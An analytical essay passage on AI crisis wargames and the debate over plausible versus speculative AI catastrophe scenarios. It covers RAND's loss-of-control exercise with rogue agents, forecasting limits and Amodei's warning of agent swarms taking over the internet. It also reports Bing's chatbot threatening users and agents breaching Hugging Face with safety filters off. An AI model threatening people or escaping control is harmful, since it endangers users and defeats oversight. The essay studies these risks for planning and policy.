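AI companies have joined government exercises and run their own. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia with more than 50 specialists, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported that the agency kept the scenario confidential, as organisers of such exercises usually do. An official said the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact in an AI-related incident.

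Axios reported on the AI companies' own exercises on 9 October 2026, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). According to the article, senior executives were privately preparing for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. The companies confirmed much less than Curi reported.

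| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI holds "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios | An OpenAI spokesperson |
| OpenAI does not treat the scenarios as inevitable | An OpenAI spokesperson |
| Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are planning for a revolt against AI | Curi's reporting; no company confirmed it |
| The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress | Curi's reporting; no company confirmed it |
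| A major event will probably happen within 6 to 12 months | Many unnamed industry insiders |

OpenAI's statement doesn't mention a public revolt, Congress or the executives' involvement. Anthropic declined to comment, and Curi's article doesn't name the other companies. The expression "day after" comes from the article, which doesn't indicate that the companies use RAND's method.

Curi also reported that planners expected Democrats to gain power in the November midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI. Executives knew that regulation could not pass at the time, but wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. If this is accurate, the planning deals mainly with the political aftermath. It might help Congress understand a technical emergency, but it also gives the companies an early chance to shape the rules that would govern them. The scholar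 Sean Lawson has criticised the rehearsals.

The insiders' prediction is hard to assess because the article doesn't define a "major event". Forecasters, by contrast, answer questions with a stated threshold. People who work on worst cases every day may also come to think them more likely.

### What exercises can show

Players in an exercise can discover missing plans and unclear authority when they try to make a decision, but someone still has to check whether these gaps are real. Across the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, who might not know about a classified response plan. The European groups consisted of serving senior officials, so their uncertainty about when to declare a crisis is better evidence of a gap in government.

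Exercises can also reveal options that planners have missed. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research* traces the idea of a hotline between Washington and Moscow to a RAND game in 1961. The economist Thomas Schelling compared a game to a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew it can't judge how hard the face is to find without showing the picture to somebody else. Similarly, a scenario's author may think it obvious that rogue agents would cut off communications, but only one of RAND's four groups raised the problem.

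No exercise can show how likely its scenario is, because players begin by accepting that the attack has happened. In Robot Insurgency, the designers chose loss of control as the cause of the attack, so the four runs provide no evidence that a real attack of this kind would come from AI agents rather than people.

Exercises are also weak evidence that a remedy would work. Players can ask for a way to trace an attack within hours without having to build it, pay for it or use it.

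### Objections and the practitioners' replies

Schelling made his comparison in 1964, during an argument with two RAND colleagues, Robert Levine and William Jones. RAND reprinted the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991), and a blog post, *More on Crisis Games* (2007), summarises it. Levine worried that people who play through a plausible scenario come to see it as probable, while scenarios nobody has played seem less real. He also expected readers to mistake the results for evidence.

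Psychological research gives Levine's first worry some support, because people tend to judge an event more likely if they can picture it easily. William Schwabe, another RAND author, agreed in 1994 that games don't produce forecasts and said that a good one produces "increased understanding". That fairly describes what players gain, but a minister can still leave a game more frightened of cyberattacks than of epidemics.

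Levine also objected that games combine an invented history with players who are unlike the leaders they portray. Jones replied that designers could start from the day's newspapers and add only future equipment. He considered this imperfect but better than some alternatives, such as preparing to refight the last war. RAND's AI exercises similarly keep politics and technology close to the present unless the scenario specifies a change.

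This makes the setting more believable but leaves the designers a great deal of influence. *Moral choices without moral language* (2021), a history of RAND's games in the 1950s, finds that games designed by mathematicians led to different outcomes on the use of nuclear weapons than games designed by social scientists. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own work. The three facilitators whose experiences they report helped to design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and most players already knew more about AI than the general public.

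The groups are also small.

| Exercise | Runs | Players per run | Who decides what opponents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European exercises | 3 | 15–20 | The organisers |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 11–14 | The organisers |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8–12 | Other players, with the facilitator |

RAND replies that it chooses participants for their experience and wants a wide range of ideas, not a representative sample. A small group is enough for that purpose. The need for secure communications was worth noting even though only one of the four groups raised it. But small numbers are a good reason to repeat an exercise. If each group has a one in four chance of noticing a problem, four groups have a 68% chance of finding it between them and ten have a 94% chance.

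Running an exercise again doesn't replicate it as one would an experiment, because the players change each time. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion. Outsiders often can't repeat an exercise at all. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames, told the Hoover Institution that she had to publish the full design and data of her games so that others could replicate them, but that the US defence department generally doesn't do this.

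Designers have tried to make games more like experiments. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game that organisers could record and rerun with important variables changed. Smith and colleagues plan something similar for Robot Insurgency, and in future runs may let players trace the attack quickly or give them better-protected infrastructure. If players who could trace the attack still disagreed about how to respond, attribution would look less important than the first four runs suggested. RAND would need several groups under each set of conditions, because with only one group per set, any difference in results could be due to the players rather than the conditions.

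Another approach is to replace the human players with AI. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in a CIA journal, describes software that can run many fully automated games. This would cheaply solve the problem of having too few games, but even a thousand games would only show how the AI models tend to play, and officials might behave differently. Human players would still have to test any findings from the automated games.

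In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, game designers also advise planners to study the same problem with games, models and larger exercises in turn, since each produces a different kind of knowledge. For Robot Insurgency, technical tests could show whether agents can spread as the scenario describes, and a live drill could show whether officials can shut down a water system's remote controls in time. The designers also warn that a poor understanding of wargames' strengths and limits could let "bad games drive out good ones".

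## The dispute over plausible and speculative scenarios

Five days after Curi reported that AI companies were rehearsing for a disaster, Lawson (2026) replied in *The Day After 2* that American cybersecurity policy had followed the same script for thirty years. Sean Lawson, who has written a book on "cyber-doom" rhetoric, says that in this script experts present a catastrophic attack as inevitable and expect the public to panic. They predict that Washington will act only after a disaster, unless fear of one makes it act sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario itself as a sign of danger, and the fact that serious people are worried becomes a reason for everyone else to worry.

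One of Lawson's examples is a RAND exercise published in 1996, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and he writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is useful, but he objects to companies using untested stories to influence Congress, much as they use research reports to market their products.

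A scenario is not evidence of its own plausibility. If ten executives are worried because they all read the same scenario, their worry adds no evidence beyond what its author had.

### Thirty years of warnings and the attacks of 2026

The argument from history is weaker. If a cyber catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of going thirty years without one would be 4%. At 2% a year, that chance would be 55%. Thirty years without a catastrophe are therefore strong evidence against the most alarming predictions but very weak evidence against a moderate one. Some warnings may also look wrong in hindsight because they led to better defences.

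The record is also a poor guide if attackers' tools have changed, as they clearly had by late 2026. Educated Guesswork's *ai security policy* (2026), a working draft from July, describes AI models as very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the situation as favouring attackers. Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) reports that in September researchers at Google and Anthropic described several cases of criminals and state-backed hackers using groups of AI agents to automate attacks. Curi mentions a hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data on tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea.

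Lawson's view faced its hardest test a week after he published it. Several groups using an OpenAI model had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and news of the flaws leaked hours before the fix was due. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *The Hackening* that people at a small conference the week before had predicted a severely hostile internet within 6 to 12 months. Häggström (2026) writes in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* that those days were probably the worst the world had ever seen for cybersecurity.

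Three days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation had temporarily limited access to their sites.

Both sides can cite this episode. AI had found dangerous flaws in software that much of the internet depends on, so the earlier record is no longer evidence that such warnings are empty. But the loss of banking, power and water that the companies rehearse did not follow, partly because defenders hurried to install the fix. The discovery of the flaws was therefore not proof that the catastrophe would happen.

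### Whether policy can rest on the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more general, four-step case against speculative risks. They address only the chance that AI causes human extinction or something close to it, and they don't object to forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions.

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine.
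2. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deriving it from a reliable theory, or by having a good record of forecasting.
3. None of these works for extinction caused by AI.
4. Governments therefore shouldn't base costly restrictions on such probabilities.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. A car insurer can look at thousands of similar drivers, but no past event closely resembles an AI catastrophe. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which has also never happened, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

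Forecasters' records don't help much, because ordinary scoring barely notices someone who exaggerates rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and on those they differ by less than a percentage point. With the cut-off written as ε, the gap between their average scores under a common rule, the logarithmic score, is about ε². Luck makes an average over N events vary by roughly 1/√N, so it takes about

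N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. No real forecaster will ever make that many. In the 2022 tournament, accordingly, experienced people could give estimates of extinction that differed a hundredfold without anyone being able to tell who was right.

The best reply, which a reader made in a comment under the essay, is that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor state that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is a confident claim about a future they say nobody can estimate. They answer part of this in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable for a ban on publishing AI models, but it does little to settle whether a government should stockpile vaccines or collect incident reports,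 because those measures restrict almost nobody.

A government that declines to state a probability still makes a judgement about it. Suppose a $1 billion programme would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster. A government that rejects the programme as too expensive is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 0.1%. Governments sometimes act without estimating a probability. Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which rest on the view that some risks are intolerable and call for prohibition.

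The argument is also weaker for misuse planning than for extinction. Ransomware, espionage and epidemics have histories that give planners poor reference classes, which are still better than none, and trials can measure some of the steps that lead to harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because people can check them.

### Counting only what AI adds

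A planner could accept an estimate of an attack's probability and still ask whether AI affects it. On the marginal-risk view, only the difference AI makes should count for or against AI policy. Attackers already have search engines, textbooks and hacking tools, and restricting AI wouldn't prevent an attack that would have happened without it.

The reasoning is sound up to this point, and it is why controlled trials need an internet-only group. Some of its supporters go further. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants no new kind of regulation until people understand AI's marginal risks. He describes the discussion so far as "still very much based on research questions and hypotheticals". Seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani took the milder position that governments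 should have strong evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily, and listed research on marginal risk as one of the first milestones.

Casado's conclusion depends on the premise that marginal risk should count as zero until someone measures it. That premise is hard to defend when each generation of models lasts only a few months. A trial measures what an earlier model added, and attackers may be using a better one by the time the results are out. Casper and colleagues note that any forecast of future marginal risk will be speculative to some degree. A rule that excludes speculation would therefore exclude all future risks.

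The word "marginal" can also make a large change sound small. Sabin concludes that AI makes cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more capable without reinventing tactics that defenders already know. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, and most organisations installed the fix within 20. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, those organisations are exposed for up to 15 days, even though the tactic is the same. The PHP case suggests how short these periods have become. According to Mowshowitz, Dan Lorenc, whose company received an early warning, wrote that his team had independently found the flaw the same night.

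Still, the marginal-risk argument helps planners avoid blaming AI for harm that would have happened without it. The bank thefts in South Korea involved AI, but nobody knows whether the hacker would have failed without it. A planner who counted every such crime as harm caused by AI would overstate what controls on AI could achieve, and might neglect better bank security, which works against attackers whether or not they use AI.

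### How detail makes a scenario convincing

Planners also have to allow for the way people read scenarios. A chain of events can't be more likely than any single event in it:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

"A flood drowns 500 people" must be at least as likely as "a dam gate jams in heavy rain and the resulting flood drowns 500 people", because the first covers every way such a flood could happen. Yet the second often feels more likely because it explains what caused the flood.

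The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether added detail makes a scenario seem more likely to professional forecasters, and reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked 115 participants about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though adding an event cannot make a scenario more probable.

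This is a problem for scenario planners, since a good scenario is full of such details. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A reader who finds every step believable may find the outcome believable too. The executives in Curi's article and the players in RAND's exercises spend hours working through scenarios like this.

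People don't always make this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman found that it became much less common in one of their problems when they asked how many people out of 100 fitted a description rather than what percentage did. Detail also makes a scenario easier to check, which the experiment didn't test. A biologist can look at a ten-step scenario and say that the fourth step wouldn't work, but nobody can check the bare statement that AI will cause a disaster.

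The strongest reply is that the conjunction rule applies to a single story, while planners care about every route to the same harm. Twenty mutually exclusive scenarios with a 0.1% chance each add up to 2%. People are bad at allowing for routes they can't see. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When several main branches were left out, participants, including experienced mechanics, raised the probability of "all other problems" only a little, when they should have raised it a lot.

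Together, the two findings suggest that readers of a published list of scenarios are likely to overrate the vivid attacks on it and underrate those it omits. Their estimate of the total risk could therefore be too low even if their estimate for every attack on the list is too high.

### The case for acting before the evidence is complete

Those who want early action argue that a lack of precedent is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions when it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Yet even if each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, there would still be a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. A new AI model has an even shorter record, and the record of older models is little evidence of what a more capable one will let people do.

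Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is skewed. Some harms are hard to measure, so researchers study them less. Companies also choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing an account of the decisions behind it. Industry also pays for much of the research. Five of the seventeen academics who called for evidence-based policy in an article had business interests that it didn't disclose, including posts at Meta and AI start-ups. A note was later added to the article that some affiliations were missing, but it didn't list them.

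They compare this with tobacco, acid rain and climate change, where companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more proof. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it proves less than it seems to. By the mid-1960s researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, which the industry denied. Most of the evidence about an AI-assisted epidemic doesn't exist yet, so an honest sceptic would ask for more proof, as would a cynical lobbyist.

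Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as releasing a certain model, while process rules require steps such as registering models, assessing risks or reporting incidents. They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and argue that most would add little burden, since the leading companies have already promised to do some of them.

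California has followed roughly this course. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and wrote that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report. But this compromise works better for regulation than for emergency planning. A health department may learn from an incident report that a risk is growing, but it still has to decide how many vaccines to buy before the reports are conclusive.

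The International AI Safety Report, a review for governments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this an "evidence dilemma" in its January 2025 edition. Measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to protect people. The report described two ways to ease the dilemma. One is to agree in advance which measures new evidence will trigger, as companies do with capability thresholds. The other is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, so a developer that lacks the evidence cannot release the model.

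The harm from waiting for clear evidence of a threat depends on how long the defences take to build. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Pacifici, 2026). If a hospital needs a year to replace its old systems but waits for clear evidence that comes only six months before the attacks, it will be exposed for six months. Some of the signatories also sell the tools hospitals would buy, so the deadline deserves scrutiny. But better backups and faster repairs would be worth having even if the warning were exaggerated.

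### Two readings of 11 September

Supporters of early action often cite the 9/11 Commission's finding of a "failure of imagination". In August 2026 the House Intelligence Committee reviewed the commission's work and quoted the scholar Ben Buchanan, who sees AI as a similar challenge. Philip Bobbitt, a former White House official, wrote in September that the United States again faced predictable attacks. He expected AI-designed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI-assisted biological attacks by small groups.

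Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*, draws the opposite lesson. Officials in the late 1990s were imagining cyberattacks and biological terrorism, he points out, while al-Qaeda was preparing to hijack aircraft. He calls this a failure of overactive imagination, because officials pictured so many exotic threats that they didn't know which to focus on. To show the gap between what people feared and what happened, he cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its attempts to use biological agents such as anthrax had failed because they are very hard to make and spread.

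His point about attention is good, since an agency that studies fifty unlikely attacks has less time for the likely one. The example of Aum supports him less well, because the group failed for lack of skill, and biosecurity trials are designed to test whether AI can supply that skill. The fear of biological attack also had some basis. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States within weeks of 11 September, though this was far fewer than officials had feared.

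The commission's account falls between the two readings. It listed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, so it didn't think more ideas alone would have been enough. It also wanted officials to make imagination routine by thinking about how a surprise attack might happen, identifying the signs that would come before the most dangerous kinds, looking for those signs, and building defences. Under that procedure, analysts give a scenario further attention if it gives them signs to look for.

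### Four tests applied to one scenario

People on both sides of the dispute use different tests to decide whether a scenario is "plausible" or "speculative". Some require a causal pathway, as OpenAI's criteria do. Others require a precedent, a demonstration of at least one step, or agreement among experts. A warning from September shows how much the resulting judgments can differ.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that Amodei had in mind a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of these agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and perhaps cause hundreds of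 billions of dollars in damage. The scenario covers both agents acting on their own and agents directed by criminals. The tests give different results for this claim and for the more modest claim that AI agents could cause billions of dollars in damage.

| Test | Agents take over the entire internet | Agents cause billions of dollars in damage |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pathway | Amodei gave few details | Security experts describe one in outline |
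| Precedent | None | Yes, without AI |
| Demonstrated step | Some steps, but not lasting control | Several important steps |
| Expert agreement | Many specialists reject it | More support, but no systematic survey |

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, applied the pathway test to Amodei's warning. He called it "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape law enforcement (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). The internet is also a patchwork of different networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover hard to picture. In support of the modest claim, Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

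Precedent supports a similar conclusion. Nobody has ever taken over the internet, but in 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. That makes the modest claim plausible, but because NotPetya did not use AI, it also shows that the baseline risk without AI isn't zero.

Amodei's scenario does better on the demonstrated-step test. Agents had broken into Hugging Face, and researchers at the security firm Calif had used AI to help build a worm that could spread between WeChat accounts without anyone clicking on a link. But the Hugging Face agents were taking part in a hacking test with their safety filters turned off, and no one has demonstrated the steps that would turn an intrusion into lasting control of many networks. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks one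 of those steps is impossible because Anthropic's best models run only on machines that are in effect supercomputers. Attackers could use smaller open models instead, but they would still have to pay for computing power, which ordinary botnets hardly need.

Experts disagreed about whether a malicious swarm of AI agents is plausible. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched", while Jack Nelson of Ivanti said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could cause real disruption. Journalists collected these quotations, and nobody polled a defined group with a precise question. Numa Dhamani of iVerify identified the difficulty when she asked what "take over" means in practice. Two experts could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about the scenario because one imagines a takeover of every computer on earth and the other imagines a week of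 disruption to cloud services.

Each test can mislead planners. Schneier's contest showed that a skilled writer can supply a pathway for almost anything, so requiring a pathway doesn't exclude well-told fiction. Requiring a precedent excludes everything new. Demonstrating an easy step isn't evidence that the hard ones are possible, and experts can share a blind spot. In Amodei's case, a planner who relied on demonstrated steps would take the scenario seriously, while one who required a precedent would drop it. None of the tests supports his timeline of "within 6 to 12 months", which is a forecast and needs a probability.

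### Who decides which risks count

The choice of test matters more when the person choosing it has something to gain. AI companies can benefit from talking about dramatic risks, which make their models sound powerful and, in Lawson's view, help them influence Congress. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told Johnson that cybersecurity was serving as "an excuse" for arguments about AI doom. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) noted that debate over such scenarios had intensified since several executives endorsed a slowdown.

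Amodei committed Anthropic to the first part of his three-part plan whether or not its rivals joined in. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warning without that commitment, so the commitment is some evidence of sincerity. However, an industry-wide slowdown might also protect the companies already leading, and a sincere warning doesn't show that the scenario is right.

Companies can gain just as much from defining risks narrowly. If a risk fails a test of novelty or measurability, the company doesn't need expensive safeguards against it, and demanding proof of marginal risk can delay a law for years. The same company may present a frightening scenario to Congress and give its own engineers a short list of tracked risks. Contradictions between the two would be easier to spot if companies had to apply the same published test to both.

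Outside experts have interests too, and several of those who dismissed or supported Amodei's warning work for companies that sell protection against hackers. Officials and journalists also influence the outcome by choosing whom to ask. In *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026), Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, complained that nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response had spoken at a September briefing for senators on the dangers of AI. He was right that such people could have said which steps in a scenario were realistic. He also questioned the sincerity of people who give AI a 10% chance of killing everybody within a decade by asking whether any of them are cashing in their pensions. That test is less useful, because someone who believed this would still need a pension in the other 90% of cases.

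The law may discourage companies from writing scenarios at all. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could later show the document to a jury. Under a law like SB 53, a detailed account of how a model might help to cause a disaster could help to prove that the disaster was foreseeable. A company that doesn't write the scenario down is safer in court, but its engineers have less to test. Casper and colleagues want documentation to be compulsory partly because no developer would gain by keeping quiet if all of them had to write down their risks.
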